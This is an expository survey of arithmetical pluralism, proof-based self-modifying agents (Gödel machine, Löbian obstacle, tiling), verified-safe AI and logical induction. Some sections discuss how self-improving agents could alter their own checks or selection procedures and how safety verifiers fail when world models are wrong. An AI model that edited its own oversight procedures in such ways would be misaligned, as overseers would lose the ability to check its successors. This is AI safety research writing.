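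An obvious objection is that Field assumes what he set out to explain, because his assumption about time already contains the word "infinitely". Someone who counts some nonstandard numbers as finite could accept the same sentence while picturing a timeline with extra moments. Field can answer that time only has to have the right structure, even if we can't describe that structure in other words. On this view, our use of "second" and "earlier" connects us with real time, so the facts about time determine what those words apply to.

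This answer requires "moment" to have a definite meaning even for moments too far in the future for anyone now alive to interact with. It is not clear why that should be easier to accept than a definite meaning for "whole number". The proposal also makes arithmetic depend on cosmology. If physicists discovered that time will end, Field would lose his explanation, but few mathematicians would start to doubt that Goldbach's conjecture is either true or false.

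### Consistency is part of arithmetic

Peter Koellner argues in *Truth in Mathematics* (2009) that pluralists about arithmetic run into trouble as soon as they explain which theories they accept. He discusses Hans Reichenbach, who wrote in 1924 that mathematical axioms are arbitrary stipulations, neither true nor false, but allowed that there is a real question whether a theory is consistent. He also discusses Rudolf Carnap, who defended a similar tolerance towards mathematical theories in 1934. Gödel numbering turns the question whether a theory is consistent into a question about whole numbers, so one cannot hold that it has a true answer and also that no question of arithmetic does.

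Koellner makes the point more precise with Rosser's sentence R, which a consistent theory T neither proves nor refutes. A pluralist who regards T plus R and T plus the negation of R as equally legitimate has to believe that T is consistent. R is a claim about all proofs of R in T, and if T is consistent there are none, so R is vacuously true. Accepting both theories as consistent therefore commits the pluralist to accepting R and rejecting its negation.

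Nothing similar happens with CH, because Gödel's and Cohen's consistency proofs give no reason to prefer CH or its negation. This is the main reason pluralism is easier to defend for sets than for numbers.

A more radical pluralist could treat the theory used to establish consistency as one option among many. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis*, Koellner replies that the pluralist would then have to treat the theory used to describe those options as optional too, and so on forever. He calls the view "something of a 'moving target'". *Higher-Order Platonism and Multiversism* (2023) tries to help Hamkins answer this complaint by restating his view in Object Theory, a formal theory of abstract objects.

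Cheng (2026), in *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism*, gives the radical pluralist a better reply. The pluralist can say that a theory is legitimate *if* it is consistent, without asserting that any particular theory is consistent. This avoids Koellner's argument, but then the pluralist can never give an example of two legitimate rivals. The pluralist also still has to say what "consistent" means, and if its meaning varies from theory to theory, so does the standard of legitimacy.

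### Koellner's layered view

Koellner rejects pluralism about whole numbers. He also rejects it for statements about real numbers, where he thinks large cardinals and determinacy provide good reasons to prefer some axioms to others. He leaves the question open for CH, which is about sets of real numbers. He thinks any case for pluralism about CH should rest on a mathematical discovery, like the discovery in Einstein's physics that "at the same time" has no absolute meaning.

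One possible discovery would be a pair of equally good rival theories. If an axiom, together with large cardinals, settled every question about sets of real numbers in a way that forcing could not change, that would look like strong evidence for the axiom. But Koellner and Woodin proved in 2009 that if one axiom of this kind implies CH, another implies its negation. Their theorem does not show that any such axiom exists. If such axioms do exist and nothing else favours one of them, Koellner thinks one could arguably maintain that CH has no single truth value.

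The generic multiverse is narrower than Hamkins's. It starts from a universe with many Woodin cardinals and includes every universe reachable from it by adding sets through forcing or undoing such additions. A statement counts as true if it holds in all of these universes. They share the same whole numbers, so Con(ZFC) is true, while CH is neither true nor false. This view also avoids the regress that threatens broader ones, because its universes agree on which statements in a wide class have no truth value.

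The generic-multiverse view is vulnerable if Woodin's Ω Conjecture is true, because one could then compute a large class of generic-multiverse truths about all sets from the truths about a fixed early part of the universe. Woodin and Koellner consider this unacceptable, since the whole universe is supposed to be too rich for any early part to describe.

### Two speakers and one number line

Charles Parsons argued that two people cannot have rival but equally correct arithmetics. Suppose Ann and Bob both use PA, but Ann adds Con(ZFC) and Bob adds its negation. We can match Ann's 0 with Bob's 0, and whenever two numbers are matched, we can match their successors. By induction, all of Ann's numbers have matches, and the same reasoning applies to Bob's.

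The matching also preserves addition and multiplication, so every statement of arithmetic has the same truth value for Ann and Bob. But one of Bob's numbers is supposed to encode a contradiction in ZFC, and none of Ann's does. At least one of them must therefore be wrong. Logicians call this result internal categoricity, because the proof takes place within arithmetic and does not need set theory.

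Cheng, who draws on work by Penelope Maddy and Jouko Väänänen, points out that the proof requires more than Ann's and Bob's combined axioms. It needs a background theory of arithmetic to define the matching, and both speakers have to allow induction for properties stated in their combined vocabulary. Bob can refuse to allow this without contradicting himself. He would then have to accept that 0 has a match, that the next number after any matched number also has one, and that some of his numbers still have none. Most people understand induction as applying to any property, so Bob's refusal is a reason to doubt that he is talking about the whole numbers.

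In a 2025 paper, Lavinia Picollo and Daniel Waxman defended a pluralism about arithmetic in which conflicting theories can each be true in their own language. A language here includes both its symbols and how people use its words. A theory must be consistent and also play the role that arithmetic plays in reasoning. Picollo and Waxman accept that this view requires pluralism about formulas and proofs as well. For example, a community that believed ZFC has a proof of 0 = 1 would have its own standard of what a finite proof is.

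This makes the position coherent, but with a considerable drawback. If Bob says that a program halts, Ann cannot expect to see it halt, however long she waits. A user who asks an AI whether a program will halt normally wants to know what will happen on an actual computer, and only Ann's answer is about that.

Cheng also corrects a detail in Picollo and Waxman's argument. They write that if PA is consistent, adding either Con(PA) or its negation gives a consistent theory. But adding Con(PA) gives a consistent theory only if PA does not prove its own inconsistency, which is a stronger assumption. Adding the strengthened Ramsey theorem of Paris and Harrington requires a still stronger one. In general, the stronger an undecidable statement is, the more one has to assume about PA to know that both extensions are consistent.

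### Cheng's graded position

Cheng asks which arithmetical statements we have good reason to accept, and leaves aside whether they could be true in some other language. He argues that the strength of our reasons for accepting a statement depends on how strong a set theory is needed to prove it.

Cheng gives several reasons for Con(PA). PA plus the negation of Con(PA) is unsound and no stronger than PA, which can interpret it. PA plus Con(PA) is stronger than PA and fits into the hierarchy of theories that mathematicians use. He also appeals to Turing's theorem about repeatedly adding consistency statements. This is a weaker reason, because recognising the right sequence of theories requires already knowing the answer.

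He then sorts undecidable statements of arithmetic by what it takes to prove them:

- If ZFC proves the statement, as it does the Paris-Harrington theorem, there are decisive reasons to accept it.
- If the proof needs small large cardinals, which are compatible with V = L, the reasons are still strong. An inaccessible cardinal is one of these and implies Con(ZFC).
- If the proof needs larger cardinals, everything depends on the case for those cardinals. Cheng reports that Koellner considers measurable and Woodin cardinals well supported. For supercompact and huge cardinals, Cheng thinks that the matter is unsettled.

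Some of Friedman's statements about finite objects imply the consistency of huge cardinals. Cheng thinks we currently have no decisive reason to accept or reject these statements. He distinguishes this agnosticism from pluralism. An agnostic can expect future mathematics to provide an answer, whereas a pluralist holds that both answers are equally justified.

Cheng thinks Friedman's examples cast doubt on how clear our conception of the whole numbers is, because settling them requires disputed axioms about infinite sets. But we can have a clear conception of something and still be unable to answer every question about it. For example, the rules of chess are clear, but nobody knows whether White can force a win.

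### What an AI should answer

None of these positions by itself supports answering "false" to either question. The table gives "very probably true" because ZFC's long use is evidence that it is consistent. An AI that also accepts large cardinals could say "true".

| Position | Con(ZFC) | CH |
|---|---|---|
| Single universe | Very probably true | Unknown |
| Multiverse of all models of ZFC | No fact of the matter | No fact of the matter |
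| Generic multiverse | True, since the view assumes large cardinals | No fact of the matter |
| Feferman | Very probably true | No fact of the matter |
| Clarke-Doane | Very probably true, if consistency is an objective matter | No fact of the matter |
| Field | Very probably true, if time has the right structure | No fact of the matter |
| Koellner | True, given his case for large cardinals | Unknown, and possibly no fact of the matter |
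| Picollo and Waxman | Depends on the language | Outside their thesis |
| Cheng | Very probably true | Unknown |

An AI that answers "no fact of the matter" about Con(ZFC) cannot limit this answer to Con(ZFC). If there is no fact about whether ZFC proves 0 = 1, there may also be none about whether it proves some other statement that nobody has proved or shown to be unprovable in ZFC. The AI would then have to doubt whether its own searches for proofs have a definite goal.

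The continuum hypothesis (CH) may have an unknown truth value or none at all. Both views are defensible, but they lead to different research. If CH has an unknown truth value, an AI has reason to look for evidence that favours one candidate axiom over another. If it has none, the AI can still work out what follows from CH and from its negation, and leave the choice between them to the people who use the results.

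## Programs that reason about their own code, 2003 to 2026

An AI that rewrites itself has to judge whether the new version will be better. If it requires a proof, whether to accept its own theory becomes a practical question, because the new version will also act on proofs and the old version has to decide in advance whether to trust them.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, such as a learning algorithm, and a program that searches for proofs. The axioms for these proofs describe the hardware, the initial code, the environment and a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. A program can contain a complete description of itself without circularity, because one can write programs that print their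 own text.

The searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof of a "target theorem", the statement that carrying out this rewrite now gives higher expected utility than continuing to search. When the searcher finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite. Continuing to search would include finding and using any better rewrites later, so Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that making it is better than waiting for another.

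The theorem assumes that one can write the utility function as a formula and that the axioms are consistent. But a consistent theory can still prove false statements, and the rewrite is an improvement only if the target theorem is true, which in general requires the axioms to be sound. In particular, the axioms about the environment, which the machine takes as given, have to be right.

The machine also has to ignore any change that it cannot prove useful. Engineers often try out a change and keep it if it works, which weakens Schmidhuber's reply that people could not do much with an unprovable improvement either. The search can also be very slow, because it gives each candidate method of finding proofs a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the method's length. In a programming language with ten instructions, a method fifty instructions long would get about one part in 10^50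 of the time. Schmidhuber's guarantee about search speed leaves out constant factors of this kind, though the machine may reduce them if it proves that a faster searcher is worth installing.

### Why an agent cannot approve its own successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked when an agent that acts on proofs can approve a successor that does the same. They called agents that approve similar successors "tiling" agents, because the design repeats like tiles on a floor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as part of a wider delegation problem, which is how to build a more capable successor that still serves its maker's goals.

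*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) analyses a simple agent that has a default action, such as doing nothing. A component that nobody needs to trust suggests another action, with a proof in a theory T that this action is at least as good as the default. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the default otherwise. Anyone who believes that T's theorems are true can conclude that the agent does at least as well as its default.

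Suppose that the suggested action is to build a successor of the same design, which also acts on proofs in T. The agent needs a proof in T that building the successor is at least as good as the default. The obvious proof goes as follows:

1. T can prove, from the successor's code, that the successor will either take its own default action or take an action that T proves to be at least as good.
2. Suppose T also proves that a successor that always took its default action would do well enough to justify building it.
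3. It remains to show that any other action the successor takes is at least as good as its default. The agent knows only that T will have proved this, so it needs the principle that whatever T proves about such actions is true.

The principle in step 3 is a case of uniform reflection for T. By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves A, then A" only if it proves A. T would therefore have to prove that every action open to the successor is at least as good as the successor's default. If some action is worse, a sound T cannot prove this, and the argument fails. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

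The agent could avoid the obstacle if it knew which proof its successor would find, because it could then check that proof itself. But an agent that can work out all its successor's decisions in advance gains little from building one. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff the "Vingean Principle" that a theory of trust has to allow for successors whose choices one can't predict. The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that people cannot foresee what minds cleverer than their own will do. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where much of this work took place, announced a paper by Fallenstein and Soares on "Vingean reflection", the problem of how an agent can reason reliably about more capable versions of itself.

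An agent that keeps its present code has the same problem, because it still leaves its later decisions to a program that acts on proofs in T, namely itself. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the Gödel machine is in this position, since its alternative to each rewrite is to keep making decisions by proof. They expect this to make the machine's target theorems very difficult to prove.

### Weaker theories for later generations

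The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each later theory Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus uniform reflection for Tₙ. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent is using T₀ and cannot approve another successor by this argument. All the theories in the sequence are consistent if an inaccessible cardinal exists.

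Starting with the combined theory Tω would not remove the limit. The agent could choose any Tₙ for its first successor, but would then have at most n rewrites left. More generally, if theories are indexed by ordinals and each rewrite must lower the index, the rewrites must end, because ordinals cannot decrease forever.

The limit may not matter much in practice. A designer could start with the billionth theory in the sequence instead of the seventh, and the same large cardinal would justify it. Fallenstein and Soares are still dissatisfied with this solution, with some reason, because the last agent in the line would refuse even an obviously safe rewrite.

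### The procrastination paradox

The alternative of giving T an axiom that its own theorems are true makes T inconsistent, by Gödel's second theorem. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate what could go wrong using an agent whose only goal is for someone to press a certain button, no matter when. Its default action is to press the button now. If it waits, it will be in exactly the same situation one step later.

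The agent reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed. Since it trusts its own proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can wait. The same argument works at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

An agent that uses ZFC does press the button. It cannot prove that its later proofs will be reliable, so it cannot justify waiting and takes the default action. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as what resolves the paradox in ZFC, and warn that avoiding the obstacle might bring the paradox back. They note that an approach by Paul Christiano and others, which uses probabilities instead of proofs, suffers from almost the same paradox.

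A more promising approach limits what the agent trusts its successor to prove. Fallenstein had shown that there is an infinite sequence of sound theories, each proving that the next theory's universal arithmetical theorems are true. An agent can then approve successors indefinitely, as long as their proofs are about claims such as "at every time t, the AI has not destroyed the world". If such a claim is false, it fails at some particular time, and in a computable environment a finite calculation can show the failure. The claim that a button will eventually be pressed does not have this form, so the agent does not have to trust its successor's proof of it.

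Fallenstein and Soares showed that many ordinary goals fit this restriction if rewards count for less the later they arrive. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every pair of times s and t, the first plan's rewards up to s, plus the largest possible reward for everything after s, total at least what the second plan has earned by t. This is a universal claim when the rewards are computable fractions.

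According to *Vingean reflection open problems*, an earlier proposal, Marcello's waterfall, is subject to the procrastination paradox, while a slightly modified version, the consistency waterfall, is not. The approval argument also needs assumptions about the environment. Soares (2014) showed in *Tiling agents in causal graphs* that environments described by causal graphs with a particular structure satisfy these assumptions.

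### A self-replacing operating system

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented a different solution in HOL4, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic. They worked with a copy of the logic inside the logic, and built a model of the copy in which statements mean the same as they do outside it. Any statement the copy proves is true in this model and therefore true outside it. Building the model requires an inaccessible cardinal, but proofs in the copy cannot assume that one exists, so this method justifies only one round of trust.

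To allow more rounds, Fallenstein and Kumar added a number t to the assumption. Let L(t) say, roughly, that there are t inaccessible cardinals of different sizes. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with an updated version, including the part that controls updates. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it allows, behave safely for t updates. The system installs a new version v only if it receives a proof of this statement:

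for every t, if L(t), then Safe(t, v).

The reflection principle implies that if such a proof exists, then Safe(t, v) holds whenever L(t + 1) does. If L(t + 1) holds and the original system behaves safely until its first update, then every version it can install is safe for t updates, so the original system is safe for t + 1 updates. Reflection uses up one cardinal, and the update reduces the number of remaining updates by one. Each new version can therefore use the same argument for its successors, and no generation needs a weaker theory than the one before.

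Concluding that the original system is safe for any number of updates requires accepting L(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that assuming a Mahlo cardinal exists, which is stronger than assuming infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, is more than enough. Set theorists regard that assumption as modest, though it is an unusual one to need for protecting a file. The software worked, but an external reviewer for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, objected that the paper had no case study that used the reflection principle. MIRI acknowledged this in its reply to the reviews.

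Many updates need nothing so elaborate. If the proof checker and the rule for accepting updates never change, the designers can establish once, outside the system, that both are reliable. The proof assistant Milawa even lets a user replace its proof checker, given a proof that every statement the new checker accepts was already provable under the old one. Someone who trusts the first version then has equally good reason to trust every later one. However, new versions can only find proofs faster; they can never prove anything that was unprovable before.

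### Weaker arithmetic and weaker logics of belief

Some theories are too weak for Gödel's second theorem to apply. The logician Dan Willard constructed theories that prove their own consistency, and listed the main results in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011). Theories of this kind typically prove that any two numbers have a sum, but not that any two have a product.

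Multiplication makes a difference because it produces large numbers quickly. Doubling a number n times adds n digits to its binary form, whereas squaring it n times multiplies the number of digits by about 2ⁿ. Gödel's argument uses code numbers for proofs about other proofs, and these proofs can be far longer than the ones they describe. The argument may be impossible to carry out in a theory that cannot prove such large numbers exist. Willard adds an axiom stating that the whole theory, including that axiom, is consistent. Adding such an axiom to PA would produce a contradiction, but Willard proved that some weak theories remain consistent if the axiom covers only certain formats of proof. *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2020) studies these exceptions further.

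This is a bad trade-off for an AI that has to approve successors. The AI could still multiply particular numbers, but it would lose most general theorems about multiplication, which it would probably need to reason about expected utilities. The consistency it gained would also fall short of the reflection principle it needs.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) changes the rules for belief instead. In the standard logic of belief, an agent never believes a contradiction and believes everything the logic proves. The agent therefore believes "if I believe a contradiction, then the contradiction is true", because the "if" part never holds. By the analogue of Löb's theorem, the agent then believes the contradiction, so the logic is inconsistent. The standard logic of knowledge becomes inconsistent in a similar way.

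This analogue holds if the agent can understand sentences that refer to themselves, believes the consequences of its beliefs, believes every theorem of the logic, and, whenever it believes something, also believes that it does. Ahrenbach does not want to exclude self-referential sentences, because people understand sentences such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1+1=2". The second and third conditions belong to every standard logic of this type, so the last condition is the natural one to weaken. People do sometimes seem to hold beliefs without noticing them. But weakening this condition is not an option for a program that acts on proofs in PA or ZFC, because these theories prove that whatever they prove is provably provable.

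Löb's theorem can also help programs that read each other's code to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose each program cooperates if it finds a PA proof that the other will. PA then proves "if PA proves that both cooperate, then both cooperate". By Löb's theorem, PA also proves that both cooperate, so each program finds a proof, if it can search long enough, and cooperates. Ahrenbach mentions this research as a reason one might want agents whose reasoning obeys Löb's theorem.

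### Agents that maximise expected utility

Demski and colleagues drop the requirement of proof and study agents that choose whatever they expect to have the highest utility. They follow Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their first result concerns an agent that chooses its entire policy at once, where a policy is a rule for how to act on every possible observation. They assume that utility depends only on outward behaviour. Any policy that modifies the agent then has the same utility as one that produces the same behaviour without modifying it, so the agent never has a reason to prefer self-modification.

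Demski and colleagues do not find this result very satisfying. The agent makes a single choice at the start, so it never has to trust a later decision. An agent that chooses one action at a time faces a harder problem. For example, it might have to press a red or a green button, then press one again after losing its memory of the first choice. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, even though it would gain by changing itself into an agent that presses green.

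Their second theorem shows that an agent of this kind has no reason to modify itself if cases like this never arise. They concede that the agent then trusts itself only because of an unjustified assumption that its own decisions are good. They also consider weaker assumptions about how well an agent understands its own later choices. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* shows that if this understanding is imperfect, the agent may prefer a self-modification, but by no more than the size of the error. The error would have to shrink towards zero for all possible self-modifications alike as the agent learns, but the result does not guarantee this.

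Some people in the field now prefer probabilistic approaches. One commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about the tiling problem, gave up the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and needed solutions that look less suspicious. Fallenstein and Soares had conceded that formal logic is not a good tool for reasoning about the physical environment, but they defended studying it because an AI that needed very high confidence in some property of its successor's code would probably still use proofs.

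### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. "Behaviour" here means what a program outputs for each input, so the theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as its length.

The proof reduces the question to the halting problem. Suppose a program R decides whether any given program has some property. We can assume that a program that never halts lacks the property, since otherwise we could use the opposite property. Let g be a program that has the property. To find out whether a program p halts on input x, we write a new program that first runs p on x, ignores the result, and then does whatever g would do. If p halts on x, the new program behaves like g and has the property. If p doesn't halt on x, the new program never halts either,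 so it lacks the property. Applying R to the new program would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every program, but it leaves open the possibility of proving that a particular program, including an AI, is safe. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that only prints 0 never deletes a file. A checker can also accept only programs that come with a valid proof of safety. If the theory behind the proofs is sound, the checker will never accept an unsafe program, but it will reject some safe ones. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC and deletes a file if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the program is safe, but this cannot be proved in ZFC. A designer who needs a safety proof can avoid writing such programs.

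Schmidhuber gives a similar reply for the Gödel machine. Rice's theorem concerns behaviour on infinitely many inputs, but a real machine will encounter only a limited number of events in its lifetime. A proof can also be useful without giving the exact utility of a rewrite. It may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the short time needed to install the change, even if nobody can calculate how much the machine will gain.

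In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin applies proof-carrying updates to programming languages that let a program inspect and change itself while it runs. Programmers have found such programs very hard to reason about, because a change can alter the meaning of the code that follows. Amin argues that requiring a proof for every change makes it possible to prove properties of the whole system, and that language models and better verification tools make this worth trying again.

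### AI with proved safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes applying proofs to an AI's effects on the world as well as to its code. The proposed system has a world model, which describes how the AI's environment behaves; a safety specification, which defines what must not happen; and a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification. The guarantee is relative to the world model and must be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

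Neither Rice's theorem nor the Löbian obstacle is a strong objection to this plan. The verifier only has to handle systems that people want to use, and it can reject any it can't assess. It can also be separate from the AI and use a stronger theory, so the AI doesn't have to prove its own soundness. But if the AI can build successors that act on their own proofs, the verifier has to cover those successors too, and may need one of the constructions described above.

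A more serious objection is that a proof about a model applies to the world only if the model is accurate. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) made this point about proof-based agents in general. Such agents must assume prior probabilities for different environments, so their proofs about the environment are no more reliable than ordinary statistical calculations. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of an accident is at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model is badly wrong. The overall chance of an accident could then be slightly more than 1%, and a better proof would hardly reduce it.

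*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests making the model cautious where feasible, so that it allows for more outcomes than can really occur. If the AI is safe in every outcome the model allows, it is also safe in the real ones. The model can leave out details that don't affect safety, but it is hard to know which details those are. A model that allows for too many outcomes may also make it impossible to prove any useful system safe.

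Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews research on how world models fail. Errors can enter through the observations, the memory, the predictions, the evaluation of plans, the actions or the feedback, and may persist when the model learns from its own results. Yu concludes that one can't infer safety from accurate predictions alone. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic one that a verifier can analyse, and measure how far the two differ. This would quantify one source of error, though an agent can measure the difference only in situations like those it has already met.

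The specification may also fail to capture what people want. An operating system proven never to overwrite a file could still publish the file's contents. For a narrow property of software, a proof is very strong evidence, because people can read the specification and the model describes little more than the programming language and the hardware. But nobody has a satisfactory specification of "does not cause serious harm to people", or a model that covers all the ways harm could arise.

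### Testing instead of proof

Most recent self-improving systems no longer use proofs. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) starts with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. Improving the agent's own code is a coding task, so the agent can attempt it. In each round the system selects agents from an archive, has them produce modified versions of themselves, and tests those versions on programming tasks. It keeps the versions that still work, even if they are not the best so far, because a mediocre agent may lead to a better one later. Scores rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, another set.

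An agent that relies on tests avoids the Löbian obstacle because it never has to prove that its successor reasons soundly. But tests provide much weaker evidence than a proof. An agent that fails 3% of tasks at random has about a 5% chance of passing 100 tests in a row. If a system tries many versions and keeps those with the highest scores, some of them will have scored well by luck. Tests also cover only situations that someone thought to include.

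The agent with the highest score may not be the best one to build on. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between agents' scores on coding tests and how much later modifications improve them. Their system therefore judges an agent by its whole line of descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) lets agents share what they have learned.

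The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the procedure that selects agents and maintains the archive. Every new version has to pass through this procedure, so it serves the same purpose as a fixed verifier in an agent that acts on proofs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can edit the method they use to modify themselves and have improved their results in several fields. A bad change to that method could affect every later version, and a test that measures only coding ability might not reveal it.

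## Probabilities for unproved statements, 2012 to 2026

In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2, remained unproved, but Zhang's theorem made it look more likely. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) ask how much more likely. An AI with the calibration objective has to answer such questions, and standard probability theory can't help it do so.

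### Why ordinary probability does not fit

Probability theory works well for doubt about a hidden coin toss but fails for logical uncertainty, such as doubt about the output of a long calculation. The failure comes from the basic rule that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A.

If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact is provable in arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Anyone who obeys the rule must then be as sure of the digit as they are that 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating anything. In the same way, every theorem gets probability 1 and every refutable statement gets probability 0. Philosophers call a reasoner with such beliefs logically omniscient.

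Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no program can be logically omniscient, even about PA. Such a program would compute probabilities that give every theorem of PA probability 1 and add up correctly for mutually exclusive statements. We could then go through the sentences of arithmetic one at a time and choose either the sentence or its negation, always keeping the joint probability of our choices above zero. At least one option would work each time, because the probabilities of the two options add up to the joint probability of the earlier choices. The chosen sentences would form a complete, consistent theory that includes PA and whose sentences a computer could list. Gödel and Rosser showed that no such theory exists.

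At best, a program can keep revising its probabilities forever, so that each one approaches a final value. Mercier and colleagues consider this useless in practice. The program never guarantees that its current estimate is close to the final value, or even indicates whether it is too high or too low.

### Early proposals and Demski's prior

The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman showed that fully consistent probabilities spread weight over all the complete, consistent theories that extend the axioms, and that a sentence's probability is the total weight of the theories that contain it. He also proposed that the probability of "some number has property P" should be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. Mercier and colleagues show that if the theorems of PA have probability 1 and Gaifman's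 condition holds, every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested that a reasoner need respect an implication only after proving it. This permits doubt about the digits of π but leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof.

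In 2012 the AI researcher Abram Demski described a way to construct probabilities from random theories. The process starts with the axioms of PA and draws sentences at random, with short sentences more likely than long ones. A sentence is kept only if it is consistent with the axioms and the sentences already kept. Continued forever, this produces a complete theory, and a sentence's probability is the chance that it ends up in that theory. If PA does not refute a sentence, its probability is at least the chance that it is drawn first. A program can't always tell whether a sentence is consistent with the others, but it can approximate the process by keeping sentences until it finds a contradiction.

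In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) object that convergence of this kind is too weak a requirement. A program could give a theorem any probability until it found a proof, then switch to 1, and still converge to the right limit. If the theorem is about the output of a long calculation, the program's probability for it might be useless until it had run the calculation. They want the probabilities to reflect patterns earlier. For example, if a calculation can't output both 0 and 1, the probabilities of the two outputs should add up to at most 1 well before the program can finish the calculation.

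### An adversary who chooses the proofs

Beliefs that change with each new proof also depend on the order of the proofs. In 2016 Demski showed that an adversary can stop such beliefs from ever settling just by choosing which correct proofs to present.

Suppose a program assigns probabilities that obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and excludes whatever contradicts the theorems it has seen. Let A be a statement that PA does not decide, to which the program gives probability 1/2. An adversary looks for a statement B such that PA proves "if A, then B", but the program gives B a probability of at most 1/2 assuming A. When the adversary shows it the proof, the program excludes the cases where A is true and B is false, which make up at least half of A's probability. That leaves at most 1/4 for A, against 1/2 for "not A", so the probability of A falls to 1/3 or less. More proofs of this kind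 lower it to at most 1/5, then 1/9, and so on. Proofs of "if not A, then B" raise it again, and the adversary can alternate between the two kinds forever.

The adversary can always find a suitable B. If there were no such B, the program would give every statement that follows from A a probability above 1/2, given A, and every statement A refutes a probability below 1/2. Comparing the probabilities with 1/2 would then separate the two groups, and an extension of Rosser's argument shows that no program can separate them.

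In 2018, Sam Eisenstat found a prior that resists the attack. It treats the theorems the adversary shows as random draws from a fixed distribution over sentences, except that no draw may contradict earlier ones. However many proofs the adversary has shown, A could still be the next draw, so the probability of A never falls below the chance of drawing it. The same applies to "not A", so the probability of A also can't get arbitrarily close to 1.

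### A probability that nearly describes itself

A reasoner may also need beliefs about its own beliefs. Adding a new symbol for "true" to get round Tarski's theorem leads to the liar paradox if the symbol has to work for sentences that contain it. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried adding a symbol for probability instead. They wanted the system to satisfy the following rule for every sentence and all fractions a and b:

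if the probability of the sentence is strictly between a and b, the system is certain that it is strictly between a and b.

They proved that consistent probabilities with this property exist. To see how these avoid the paradox, let G be a sentence equivalent to "the probability of G is less than 1". If G's probability were less than 1, the rule would require the system to assign probability 1 to that fact, and so to G, which is a contradiction. The probability of G is therefore exactly 1. Because G is equivalent to the claim that its probability is less than 1, the system must also assign that claim probability 1. The claim is false, but the error is infinitesimal, because the system also assigns probability 1 to the claims that G's probability is above 0.99, above 0.9999 and above any other fraction below 1.

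MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The result is consistent with the theorem because the theorem concerns exact truth, while the new symbol is accurate only to within an arbitrarily small margin. The proof gives no way to calculate the probabilities, and the theorem of Mercier and colleagues implies that no program could.

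### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction* describes probabilities that a program can compute. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that these will be inconsistent at any given time, but require that no efficient program can keep profiting from the inconsistencies.

The idea comes from an argument for the rules of probability that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti made in the early twentieth century. Someone whose probabilities break the rules will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that is sure to lose money. A bookmaker who knows a theorem that you don't can also offer you a bet that you are sure to lose, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe from every Dutch book. Garrabrant and colleagues require safety only from betting strategies that an efficient program can find.

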